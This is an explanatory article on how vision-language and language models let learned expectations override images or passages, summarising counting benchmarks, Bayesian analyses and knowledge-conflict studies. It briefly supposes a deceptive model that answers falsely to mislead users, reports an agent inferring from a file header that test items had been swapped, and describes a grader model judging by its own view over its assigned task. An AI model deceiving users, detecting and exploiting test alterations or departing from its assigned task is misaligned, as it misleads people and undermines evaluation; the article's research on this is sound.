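# When learned priors override observation in deployed AI agents

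## What does it mean for a prior to override an observation?

A prior is what a model expects to be true before it takes in the current input, and it comes mostly from training. An observation is what the current input shows, whether that input is an image, text, a data file or a program's output. Prior override happens when the model's answer or action follows the prior even though a reliable observation contradicts it. For example, an AI model that reads images will often say a dog has four legs when the photograph has been edited to show five. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues tested five models on pictures of 68 five-legged mammals, and the models gave the right count about 2.5% of the time. Such errors do the most harm where the unusual case is the important one, such as an abnormal finding in a medical scan, and the wrong answer reads as fluently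 as a right one, as Vankadaru and DuTell point out in *Believing Is Seeing* (2026).

### Models, context and agents

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), written p(next token | all tokens so far). It writes by choosing a token from that distribution, adding it to the text, and computing again. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that actually came next across a huge body of text get higher probabilities.

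A language model picks up facts by learning to predict text. Text about dogs mentions four legs far more often than five, so weights that predict such text well put a high probability on "four" wherever a sentence calls for the number of a dog's legs. Researchers call facts stored this way parametric knowledge, because the weights are the model's parameters. A simple prior can be read directly from the probabilities. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave several small open models fifty versions of an unfinished sentence about a coin toss and compared the probabilities of heads and tails. Every model favoured heads. Models not trained to follow instructions still put roughly 60 to 80% on heads even when the prompt stated a different bias for the coin.

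A model's context is everything it can read when it answers: the question, any accompanying documents, and the earlier conversation. The model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so it can get new information about a particular case only through the context.

A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which a network called a vision encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, and a further step converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The resulting visual tokens are placed in the model's context, usually before the question. Developers build these systems on language models that have learned from text alone or from text mixed with images. Vo and colleagues argue that a vision-language model may therefore inherit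 strong expectations about chickens, flags and dogs from writing as well as from pictures.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop. At each step it writes code or calls a tool, the result enters its context, and it chooses what to do next, until it gives a final answer. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) formalises this loop for agents that analyse scientific data. The data can reach the answer only through tool results, while the weights carry whatever the model learned beforehand. A correct answer could have come from the data, the weights, or both.

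### Bayes' rule and the five-legged dog

Answering "four" is not always a mistake, even when something in the picture looks like a fifth leg. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why. It is easiest to use in terms of odds, where the odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

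The likelihood ratio measures how much more often the evidence turns up when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose that one dog picture in a thousand shows five legs and the rest show four. Suppose also that a visual system reads "five" for 95% of five-legged dogs and 1% of four-legged ones, a likelihood ratio of 95. One reading of "five" then moves the odds of five legs from a prior of 1:999 to 95:999, a probability of about 9%. Among 100,000 pictures, the system would read "five" for 95 of the 100 five-legged dogs and 999 of the 99,900 four-legged ones. Most readings of "five" are therefore mistakes, so "four" is the sensible answer even when the system reads "five".

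A second, independent reading of "five" multiplies the odds by 95 again, to 9,025:999, and raises the probability to about 90%. But if the system mistook a shadow for a leg the first time, a second look at the same shadow adds little. A single reading would also be enough for about 90% if the system misread only one ordinary dog in 10,000. The prior matters just as much. In a folder where half the pictures are edits, the prior odds are even, and one reading from the original system gives about 99%.

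Following a prior can be rational, but it becomes an error once the observation is reliable enough to outweigh the prior. The pictures researchers use in these tests are generally that reliable. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) showed people pictures of familiar things with the wrong number of parts. People saw each picture for a few seconds, and the majority answer was right for 97.5% of the pictures.

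Following the prior is also an error when the task is to report the input, however likely the prior is to be right about the world. If a user asks what a thermometer displays and it shows 80 degrees in a cold room, the correct answer is "80". The model may add that the thermometer is probably broken. If the model reports 18 instead, it has answered a question about the room's temperature and hidden the only sign of the fault.

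### A wrong prior or too little weight on the evidence

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. In base ten, the claim that the dog has five legs starts at −3.0, and each reading of "five" adds 1.98. The claim becomes the more probable one when the total passes zero.

Two faults can keep the total too low. The prior may be wrong for the situation. A prior of −3.0 suits a family album but is far too low for the folder of edits, where the sum should start at 0. Or the system may give the evidence too little weight. If it counts each reading at half its value, two readings add only as much as one should, and the probability reaches only 9% instead of 90%. The system answers "four" in both cases, but a warning that edited pictures are common would address only the first fault.

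Telling the faults apart takes separate measurements. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four models a passage and an image that supported different answers to the same question. They recorded each model's preference between the two answers with neither source in the context, with the passage alone, with the image alone and with both. Then they fitted the equation

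preference with both = prior + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

It accounted for 69 to 86% of the variation, depending on the model, in held-out examples where both sources were degraded. One of the models, Qwen3.5, put more weight on images than on text, but it still leaned towards the text on a set of real-world scenes where the passages stated their answers outright and supplied nearly three times as much evidence as the images. Anyone who looked only at its answers would have concluded that the model was biased towards text.

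The method comes from the study of human perception. Psychologists first described conflicts between the senses as one sense dominating another, then found that degrading vision could change which sense dominated. Barua and colleagues estimate the weights from behaviour. They do not claim that the models are rational, and their theory does not predict what the weights should be. They also did not vary the prior independently of the evidence.

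Vankadaru and DuTell's study is closer to the case of the dog. They measured the strength of each prior by asking the question without the image, then blurred the images or added noise to them. On ten of eleven open models, a clearer image and a weaker prior each made the image's answer more likely, and the two effects added up in log-odds much as Bayes' rule would suggest. But together they explained only 3 to 10% of the variation between items, so the rule describes a tendency and predicts individual answers poorly.

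It is unclear which of the two faults is more common. Gupta and colleagues showed their models sequences of coin flips and found that the estimates moved roughly as Bayes' rule requires, with most of the remaining error coming from the initial bias towards heads. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models flips one at a time and found that their estimates usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models stayed too close to even odds, while larger ones often moved too far towards certainty. The set-up may explain part of the disagreement, since *BayesBench* also found that small models could behave differently when given the same flips in a single prompt. *BayesBench* also compares the models with a reasoner that starts with no opinion about the coin, and in that comparison a model with a strong prior near 50% would look much the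 same as one that underweights each flip.

### Failures that look similar

An error counts as prior override only if the model already had an expectation, the input clearly contradicted it, and the model's answer matched the expectation. Vankadaru and DuTell check the first condition for each item, keeping a picture for a model only if that model prefers the usual answer when it has no picture. Several other failures meet some of these conditions.

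The most obvious rival explanation is that the model did not perceive the image correctly. Veikherman and colleagues distinguish errors in which the model's internal representation of the image lacks the necessary evidence from errors in which the model fails to use evidence that is there. The final answer looks the same in both cases, but the pattern of errors gives a clue. A model that simply counts badly should spread its mistakes over several numbers, whereas 77% of the mistakes that Alzahrani and colleagues recorded on edited pictures were exactly the usual count. These are prior-following errors, wrong answers that match what is normally true. Vo and colleagues found that a simple classifier could recover the number of legs from the vision encoders' output with about 95% accuracy, so the information was present at that stage, though the rest of the model may not have been able to use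 it.

A model that describes a picture nobody supplied, or makes up a reference, may well be drawing on its priors. This is a different failure from overriding an observation, because the model had no observation to override.

A model that encodes the fifth leg but answers "four" need not be lying. A deceptive system would answer "four" in order to make the user believe it, and its answers should vary with what the false belief would achieve. The behaviour that Vankadaru and DuTell measured fits a more ordinary explanation, since the outcome shifts with blur and with the strength of the prior, and the models process images that agree with the prior by the same internal route as images that conflict with it.

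Reasoned distrust is harder to separate from prior override, because it can be the right response. A biologist whose data contradict a well-established result may reasonably suspect a mislabelled sample before doubting the textbook. Such distrust rests on grounds for doubting the source, and a good report states them. Zhang and Li considered whether reasoned distrust could justify agents keeping a textbook answer after the data had come to support another one, but in most of those runs the agent never mentioned a conflict. An agent may also note that something is odd but still give the expected answer, which Zhang and Li call "noticing without acting". Noting an oddity is not in itself a reason to reject the data.

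### Counterfactual tests

Ordinary accuracy cannot reveal prior override when the prior happens to be right. In the world of the worked example, a program with no access to the pictures could score 99.9% by answering "four" every time. Among real models, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on the unedited pictures from Alzahrani and colleagues but 47.5% on the edited ones.

Whether an answer depends on the evidence is a question about what the agent would have done with other evidence, so even close study of a single run cannot settle it. Zhang and Li give a short proof. For any run, including its steps and final answer, two agents could produce exactly that run on the original data but differ on altered data, where one would change its answer and the other would keep it. A grader who sees only the original run has to give both agents the same mark.

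A counterfactual test therefore changes the evidence in a known way and runs the same model again. Zhang and Li keep the evidence, withdraw it or reverse it, where reversing means that the data now support a different answer. Applied to an ordinary dog, the scheme looks like this:

| Edit | Picture | Answer that follows the evidence | Answer that follows the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence kept | Same dog, different lawn | Four | Four |
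| Evidence removed | Tall grass hides the legs | Cannot tell | Four |
| Evidence reversed | A fifth leg added | Five | Four |

Keeping the evidence serves as a control, because models can give different answers to the same input on different runs. Answer changes after a meaningful edit therefore mean little unless they are more frequent than changes after reruns or irrelevant edits. Removing the evidence tests whether the answer depended on it, but the result can mislead in a multiple-choice test, where an agent may still reach the original answer by ruling out the other options. Reversing the evidence is the sharper test, because the input then supports a different answer. Zhang and Li combine the tests into a stricter score, evidence-grounded accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if the agent also responds to removal and follows reversal.

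The edits have to change what the data support without leaving other signs of tampering. Zhang and Li recompute a reference statistic on every altered file to confirm that the data now support the intended conclusion. During development, one of their agents inferred that two items had been swapped because a compressed file's header still contained a file name, so they now write every version, including the original, with the same program.

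Another approach leaves the evidence alone and weakens the cue for the prior. In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) showed 14 models the final positions of board games and asked who had won or lost, first under the usual rule and then under a reversed one, so that three in a row loses at noughts and crosses. Average accuracy fell from 67.1% to 52.5%. The boards were identical, so differences between the pictures cannot explain the drop. When Alam replaced "winner" and "loser" with meaningless tags, accuracy under the reversed rule rose to 63.1%. It fell back to 53.5% when the prompt included an explanation that one tag meant a favourable outcome and the other an unfavourable one. The models failed to apply a rule in the prompt, not a detail of the picture, and a gap of about ten points remained when Alam supplied the boards as plain text.

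## Do vision models report what an image shows or what is usual?

When a picture shows a familiar thing with an unusual number of parts, vision-language models often report the usual number. In 2025, leading models gave the usual answer to about three-quarters of the questions in the best-known test. In another test in 2026, sixteen models averaged 92% on ordinary pictures but only 50% on edited versions of them.

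Most of the evidence comes from counting, because a count has one correct answer that anyone can check. Many earlier tests put the false belief into the question, for example by asking whether the mouse is smaller than the cat when the picture shows the opposite. A wrong answer to such a question might come from its wording. Vo and colleagues therefore built their test, VLMBias, published in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, around neutral questions, such as how many legs an animal has.

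### VLMBias and the models of 2025

VLMBias contains 1,392 images from seven domains. Vo and colleagues made the animal and logo images with image generators and the rest with code. Reviewers rejected unclear images. The generators also had priors, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four rings when the researchers requested an Audi with five. The table gives average results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

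| Domain | Change | Images | Correct (%) | Usual answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 273 | 2.1 | 94.1 |
| Car and shoe logos | Different number of stripes, rings or points | 207 | 6.1 | 93.0 |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 120 | 9.3 | 88.9 |
| Chess and Chinese chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 144 | 26.3 | 67.9 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 84 | 2.3 | 93.5 |
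| Optical illusions | Half altered so that the right answer reverses | 396 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.4 | 43.5 |

To check that the models knew the usual answers, Vo and colleagues used 66 unedited pictures from every domain except the grids, which they had invented for the test. All five models identified every subject and gave every usual answer correctly. On VLMBias, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, ranging from 13.88% for GPT-4.1 to 20.25% for o4-mini. They incorrectly gave the usual answer 75.70% of the time, and the remaining 7.25% of answers were wrong in some other way.

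The optical illusions raise the average accuracy because half of them are the original illusions and each question has only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The models averaged 78.02% on the originals and 23.74% on the altered versions. Average accuracy across the other six domains is 11.4%. The grids also differ from the other domains because the expectation comes from the neighbouring cells, not from training.

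Some of the errors probably involve perception. The models scored 17.57% on shoe logos but 0.44% on car logos, which take up much less of the picture. In flags, they did better with stars, which stand apart, than with stripes, which touch one another. But sharper images helped only a little, with accuracy rising from 15.43% on images 384 pixels across to 18.28% on images three times as large.

The wrong answers were also stable. Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 each question five times, and the models repeated their most common answer 93% of the time and rated their confidence at 91% on average. Asking directly about the anomaly did not help much. The five models were right 25.11% of the time when asked whether an animal with five legs had four, or an equivalent question in another domain.

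Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible raised their accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check their answers raised it by 2.70.

Changing the picture had a larger effect. Removing or replacing the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and cut the share of usual answers to 35.12%. For the animals, this meant cropping the picture to the legs, which removed much of what identified a dog as a dog. Writing the subject's name above the picture, such as "Adidas" over a shoe, lowered accuracy by 4.49 points, and by more than six points for o3 and o4-mini, two models that can reason at length before answering. Both results suggest that recognising the subject prompts the usual answer.

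Accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of about 40%, then fell. Models may reason longer about harder pictures, so the fall does not prove that extra reasoning lowers accuracy. The o3 model did not reason at all on 36% of the questions. Giving o4-mini tools to crop and zoom raised its accuracy by only 1.9 points, and the model used them on fewer than a third of the questions.

Vo and colleagues later tested two newer models. Grok 4 scored 17.71% and GPT-5 scored 30.72%. Much of GPT-5's gain came from chess pieces, where it scored 84.72%, compared with 4.76% on animals.

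### SABRE-Prior and the models of 2026

VLMBias scores have risen a good deal since then. In *SABRE*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 3.5 Flash on VLMBias and four other tests of whether models report what a picture shows when it conflicts with what is usual. The table compares Gemini's scores with the best that Vo and colleagues listed for older models. Scoring rules may differ between the two columns.

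| Test | Earlier best (%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VLMBias | 20.3 (o4-mini) | 60.3 |
| HallusionBench | 31.4 (GPT-4V) | 81.6 |
| ViLP | 70.0 (Claude Sonnet 3.5) | 70.3 |
| PhD-ccs | 81.2 (GPT-4o) | 82.3 |
| VLind-Bench | 89.4 (GPT-4o) | 90.0 |

Gemini's 60.3% on VLMBias covers both counting and yes/no questions. Including the yes/no questions cannot explain the rise, because the models of 2025 averaged only 25% on them. The 90.0% on VLind-Bench, which uses generated pictures that contradict common knowledge, is only slightly above GPT-4o's earlier score.

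Lan and colleagues concluded that fixed tests become too easy as models improve, and built a process for making harder ones. A language model writes specifications for unusual pictures, image generators produce the pictures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash answers questions about them. The process discards every question Gemini gets right. People then check what remains and repair faulty pictures, questions or answers.

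SABRE-Prior, the test they made this way, has four subsets of 100 cases:

- Context puts an unexpected object in a familiar scene, such as a toaster in place of a laboratory microscope.
- Texture gives a familiar object the wrong material, such as fur on a ceramic mug.
- Attribute changes the number of parts, as in a chair with five legs.
- Language Elicitation suggests an answer that the picture cannot support, for instance by asking what is inside a closed box. The correct answer is "unknown", so this subset is closer to the problem of missing inputs than to prior override.

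| Model | Context (%) | Texture (%) | Attribute (%) | Language Elicitation (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 40 | 17 | 58 | 31.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7 | 52 | 17 | 17 | 23.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 3 | 46 | 14 | 29 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 52 | 26 | 11 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 28 | 20 | 23 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 4 | 28 | 16 | 23 | 17.8 |

The test consists of questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash failed, so the scores do not measure how often models misreport unusual pictures in general. The other five models were not used to select the questions but still averaged below 32%, which suggests that they share many of Gemini's weaknesses. Gemini later got about half of the Texture cases right, perhaps because reviewers had corrected some pictures and answers after the questions were selected.

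The scoring in Context and Texture is also strict. Each case pairs an ordinary picture with an edited one, and a model passes only if it correctly answers two yes/no questions about each. A model that answered 80% of the questions correctly, with independent errors, would pass only 41% of the cases. Random guessing would pass about 6%, and the six models averaged 4.2% on Context. A model that reported the microscope in both pictures would fail every time, so consistently following priors could produce a score below chance. The filter could also produce one.

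Lan and colleagues also told the models not to explain their answers and limited most of them to 16 tokens or fewer. The results therefore describe quick answers, and a model that reasons first might do better.

### Do errors cluster on the usual count?

CounterCount is better suited to this question because Alzahrani and colleagues did not select its pictures based on whether a model failed on them. They made 554 pairs of pictures covering 379 subjects in 17 categories. Each pair contains an ordinary picture and an edited version that changes the number of parts, for example by giving a rabbit four ears or a car six wheels, but keeps the same viewpoint, lighting and background. Most of the counts are small, because models often miscount large numbers of things even without a learned prior about the answer.

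The study tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched off. These are the newest models in any study here, though stronger ones have appeared since. The models chose from four numbers that always included the usual count and the correct one. They averaged 91.6% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on edited ones. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and did almost as well on the edited ones. Gemma 4 31B was the best model on the edited pictures, at 64.6%.

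On edited pictures, the models chose the usual count 39.1% of the time and another wrong number 11.4% of the time, so the usual count made up 77% of their errors. A model that could not count and picked at random among the three wrong options would choose the usual count in only a third of its errors. The share was still 74% when the models had to supply their own number, so the list of options did not create the pattern.

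Models gave the usual count for 73% of the edited pictures of insects and other crawling creatures, but for only 9% of the edited pictures of houses and other buildings. One possible reason is that insects nearly always have the same number of legs, whereas a cottage can have one chimney or three.

Alzahrani and colleagues argue that the models recognise a subject at a glance and recall its usual count instead of counting. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, which suggests that the picture prompts the recall and the wording does not. The researchers then tried to interrupt it:

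- Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on edited pictures by 4.3 points.
- A warning that some images were altered also raised it by 4.3 points, to 53.8%.
- Letting four of the models reason first raised their accuracy by 3.8 points.
- Making the open models give more internal weight to the relevant parts of the image raised accuracy by 3.3 points, using the best of twelve settings for each model.

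All four results fit the diagnosis, but each recovers at most about a tenth of the 42-point drop. The blurring test may understate the effect of recognition, because a sharp leg or feather can still reveal that the subject is a bird. Cropping and background removal in VLMBias hid more of the subject's identity and had a much larger effect.

### Do the models simply count badly?

These models count badly, and their high scores on ordinary pictures do not show otherwise. In CounterCount, accuracy on ordinary pictures did not decline as the number of parts grew, but on edited pictures it fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. A sceptic could therefore argue that the models would miscount anything and that editing the pictures merely exposes the weakness.

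Models also count poorly when they are less likely to give the usual answer. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, wrong answers other than the usual one rose from about 7% to 27%. In another experiment, they gave o4-mini labelled examples of normal and five-legged animals, then a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. It gave the usual answer 13% of the time, down from 97%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%. Most of its answers were some other wrong number. GPT-4.1 reached 61% accuracy with the same help, so the weakness differs between models.

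Pictures with no usual count give a cleaner measure of counting. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models on images of up to 50 circles, stars or other plain shapes. The models were fairly accurate below ten objects and got worse as the number rose. In a small pilot by Lan and colleagues, six leading models counted dozens of objects among lookalikes, and none got more than one picture in twenty right. Those pictures had passed through the same filter as SABRE-Prior, so the results also overstate how often models usually err.

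Poor counting cannot fully explain why models give the usual count instead of the actual one. In CounterCount, the models gave the usual count for 64 to 67% of pictures with parts removed, compared with 22 to 36% of pictures with parts added, even though fewer parts should be easier to count. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook, and that the models fill the gap from prior knowledge.

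In two of Alam's board games, Reversi and dots and boxes, the player with more pieces or boxes normally wins. A model has to compare the same two totals whether the rule is the usual one or the reverse, but reversing it cut average accuracy from 71.9% to 51.8% in Reversi and from 73.8% to 50.0% in dots and boxes. When Alam asked which player had more or fewer, without mentioning winners, accuracy on the two questions differed by only about four points in Reversi and less than one in dots and boxes. Poor counting therefore cannot explain the larger drops under the reversed rule.

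Vo and colleagues also found a small model that could count the extra legs. Moondream, which has 2 billion parameters, can mark the position of each object it finds, and the researchers counted the marks. It scored 74.36% on the animals, while the five leading models, which could answer without locating each leg, averaged 2.12%. Moondream scored only 1.79% on game boards and 0% on the patterned grids.

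The two explanations are compatible, and poor counting can strengthen the effect of a prior. By Bayes' rule, a model whose counts are unreliable should rely more on the usual number. That reliance is less justified when the parts are few and clearly visible, as in most of CounterCount, but three-quarters of the errors there still match the usual count. The prior seems to be the larger problem for small counts, though a model that ignored its prior would often still get large counts wrong.

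### Are edited pictures a fair test?

Another objection is that the models may fail because image generators can leave odd textures and joins in the pictures. Lan and colleagues tested this by editing 20 real photographs in the same way as their generated Attribute pictures. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 30% of the edited photographs right (6 of 20), compared with 26% of the generated pictures (26 of 100).

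This control is useful but weak. It used only 20 pictures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%, and Lan and colleagues ran it on a single model. The photographs were also edited, so the comparison shows at most that generated scenes are not the main difficulty, and it cannot rule out a problem with the edits themselves.

Other results make it less likely that generator artefacts explain the errors. Vo and colleagues drew their game boards with code, which leaves no such artefacts, and the models still scored 2.26% on them. People also did well on the generated pictures. In a study with 78 participants, Vo and colleagues briefly showed the animals and asked how many legs each had. People answered correctly for half of the altered animals after seeing them for 0.2 seconds, and for up to 93.75% with longer viewing. Artefacts would also not explain why the wrong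 answers in both VLMBias and CounterCount are mostly the usual number.

None of these studies measures how often models miss a real anomaly in an unedited photograph. Alzahrani and colleagues used synthetic pictures because a fair comparison needs two images that differ only in the count, and such pairs are extremely hard to find in nature.

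## Do models read the document they are given or recall what they learned?

Leading models of 2026 nearly always follow a short passage that contradicts what they learned, as long as it is the only evidence and they can copy the answer from it. They give the learned answer more often when other evidence supports it or when they have already given it, and some also do so when answering takes more than copying from the passage. Text is easier to study than pictures in one respect, because a sentence states the unusual fact and the model doesn't have to count anything. In a long document, though, a model may miss the sentence, and many experiments can't show whether it did or whether it read the sentence and still answered from memory.

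### The basic experiment

Researchers test this by asking a question that the model can answer from memory. They then supply a passage with a different answer, ask again, and record whether the model gives the remembered answer, the passage's answer or something else. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, generated such passages automatically by swapping names. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in April 1917, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". When they asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

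The model was T5, which they had trained to answer questions with the help of one retrieved passage. They counted only questions that it had answered correctly with the original passage, and their main measure was the memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = remembered answers ÷ (remembered answers + passage answers)

The ratio was 27% on test questions whose answers had also appeared in the training set, but only 1.5% on the rest. The answers the model recalled therefore came mostly from its training for this task. The ratio leaves out answers that matched neither source. These were common after a swap, when the model rarely gave the passage's answer much more than half the time.

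Swapping names in a passage can leave clues to the original answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a passage in which London has become the capital of the United States but still has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." To avoid such clues, the researchers had ChatGPT write a passage from scratch for each false answer. They first had the model under test answer from memory and explain its answer. They then chose a different answer of the same kind, had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it, and used a separate program to check that the passage did support it. They dropped any question on which the model changed its answer after reading its own explanation, because its memory there was not firm.

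Eight models then chose between the remembered answer, the contrary answer and "uncertain". When given two fluent passages supporting the contrary answer and none supporting the remembered one, ChatGPT followed the passages about 96% of the time (a memorisation ratio of 3.7%) on PopQA, a set of questions about named people, places and works. GPT-4 followed them 91% of the time and PaLM 2 84%. The range was wider on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, from 97% for ChatGPT to 55% for the small open model Vicuna-7B.

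ChatGPT and GPT-4 kept their remembered answers more often when the context also contained their own explanations of those answers. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT's ratio rose from 4% to 43% and GPT-4's from 9% to 65%. Even with two passages contradicting its answer and one supporting it, GPT-4 kept the answer half the time. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, after the human habit of favouring evidence for existing beliefs.

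Bayes' rule suggests a more charitable reading. Two equally strong passages on opposite sides cancel out, so the answer should depend on the prior, and a model with a firm and accurate memory should keep its remembered answer nearly every time. However, GPT-4's memory was not that accurate, since it had answered only 51% of the PopQA questions correctly without help. The supporting passage was also in the model's own words, which may have given it an advantage over an equally good passage by someone else.

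The effect of order is harder to defend, because the evidence was the same either way. The ratio for Llama 2 7B was 33% when the passage supporting the remembered answer came first and 83% when the contrary passage came first.

### What the task asks for

Most of the passages that contradict what the model learned in training are false in these experiments. As with the faulty thermometer, a model that gives the true answer is wrong only if its task was to report the input. Many experiments leave the task unclear, but in *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied it deliberately.

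They began with questions that have at least two documented answers and found which one each model gave consistently across several wordings. The model then received a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. One question concerned the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model attributed them to a boulder from an asteroid impact, the plausible passage might credit the gravity of Mars and the implausible one a dance party. The passages appeared in five tasks:

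- copy out the sentence that answers the question;
- answer from the passage alone;
- answer from memory and ignore the passage;
- report both the remembered answer and the passage's answer;
- answer from two passages that disagree, with no instruction about which to prefer.

The study tested five small open models and GPT-5.2. When the models had to answer from a passage alone, all six did worse if the passage contradicted what they had learned. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, scoring about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on passages that agreed with its memory. Contradictions made little difference when the models only had to copy the relevant sentence from the same short passages, so failure to find that sentence is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

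GPT-5.2 also made the opposite mistake, relying on the passage when instructed to use its own knowledge. Under that instruction, it scored 89% when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 34% when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 72% when the contradiction was implausible. A general preference for one source cannot explain both this mistake and the model's use of memory when it was supposed to read the passage.

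The same conflict affects models that grade other models' answers. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o check 50 written answers against reference answers, then compared its verdicts with people's. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people and 0.90 among the people. In one case, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The response agreed but repeated advice from an absurd passage about sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, which was sound medical judgement, but its task was to check whether the response matched the reference.

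### A lone sentence and a competing answer

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that earlier studies disagree because they tested different situations. The document may be the only thing in the context, it may compete with an existing answer, or the instructions may specify which source to use.

The experiment used 450 PopQA questions, split equally among obscure, middling and famous subjects according to their Wikipedia page views. In the simplest condition, a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, came just before the question. In another, the model first answered unaided. The user then wrote that a new source disagreed, supplied the false sentence and repeated the question. A further test used 100 questions and instructed the model to rely either on the document or on its own knowledge. The table shows how often each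 model followed the false sentence.

| Model | Sentence alone, famous subjects (%) | After own answer, obscure subjects (%) | After own answer, famous subjects (%) | Told to use the document (%) | Told to use own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 100 | 11.8 |
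| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 100 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 100 | 50.6 |

A single unsupported sentence was enough to make four of the five models contradict even a famous fact. For most of them, how well known the fact was made a difference only after they had given their own answer. Gemini hardly resisted unsupported claims until it was instructed to.

Without a document, the models answered between 40% (DeepSeek) and 62% (GPT-5.5) of the 450 questions correctly, so the false sentence often contradicted little more than a guess. But the two strongest models also followed the false sentence on most of the questions they had originally answered correctly, Claude on 93% and GPT-5.5 on 98%, when a prompt restated their earlier answer and then presented the false sentence.

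Quoting the model's earlier answer in the user's message had much less effect than including it as the model's own turn in the conversation. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98% of the time with the quotation and 84% of the time with the earlier turn. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the exchange makes the model's memory compete with the document. The model may instead be sticking to what it has already written, wherever that answer came from. Replacing its earlier answer with one it would never have given would help separate the two explanations.

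Some of the resistance was also reasonable. Llama was the model most likely to reject a lone sentence. The false sentences it rejected included one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul, and another that credited *Breaking Bad* to a director who had died decades before the series was made.

Task difficulty probably explains why models followed the document perfectly here, while *Task Matters* found a 31-point drop. The document here was one sentence that contained the answer in almost the same words as the question, so models could answer by copying, which contradictions did not disrupt in *Task Matters* either. *Task Matters* used longer passages, often required some inference, and had the models write an explanation before choosing from four options. Each of these differences gives learned facts another chance to influence the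 answer.

The amount of evidence also matters. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) extended the name-swapping experiment to models that read many retrieved passages at once. According to Jeripity Venkata, less than 3.6% of the answers came from memory when the models had 50 to 100 passages.

### Wording and surroundings

Small changes to a prompt can reverse the outcome. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models on short prompts that state a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask what the country's capital is. They paired 218 countries with other countries' capitals to make 47,299 such prompts, added five other kinds of fact, and then changed one feature at a time:

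- Replacing the bare sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models follow the context more often. The median gain was 19 points, and the gains ranged from 1 to 57.
- Repeating the false sentence once was enough to make every model in the Pythia family follow it 85 to 97% of the time.
- In 17 of the 31 models, facts about frequently mentioned countries were clearly harder to displace. The effect vanished in Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study.
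- Rewording the question changed the share of remembered answers by as much as 95 points within a single model.

Qwen3-14B changed the most. It never gave the remembered capital in response to the standard question. When the question was replaced with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it gave the remembered capital 95% of the time, even though the false sentence was still there. "Of course" normally introduces common knowledge, so the model may have just continued the sentence in the usual way. The new wording arguably sets a different task, much as an explicit instruction does.

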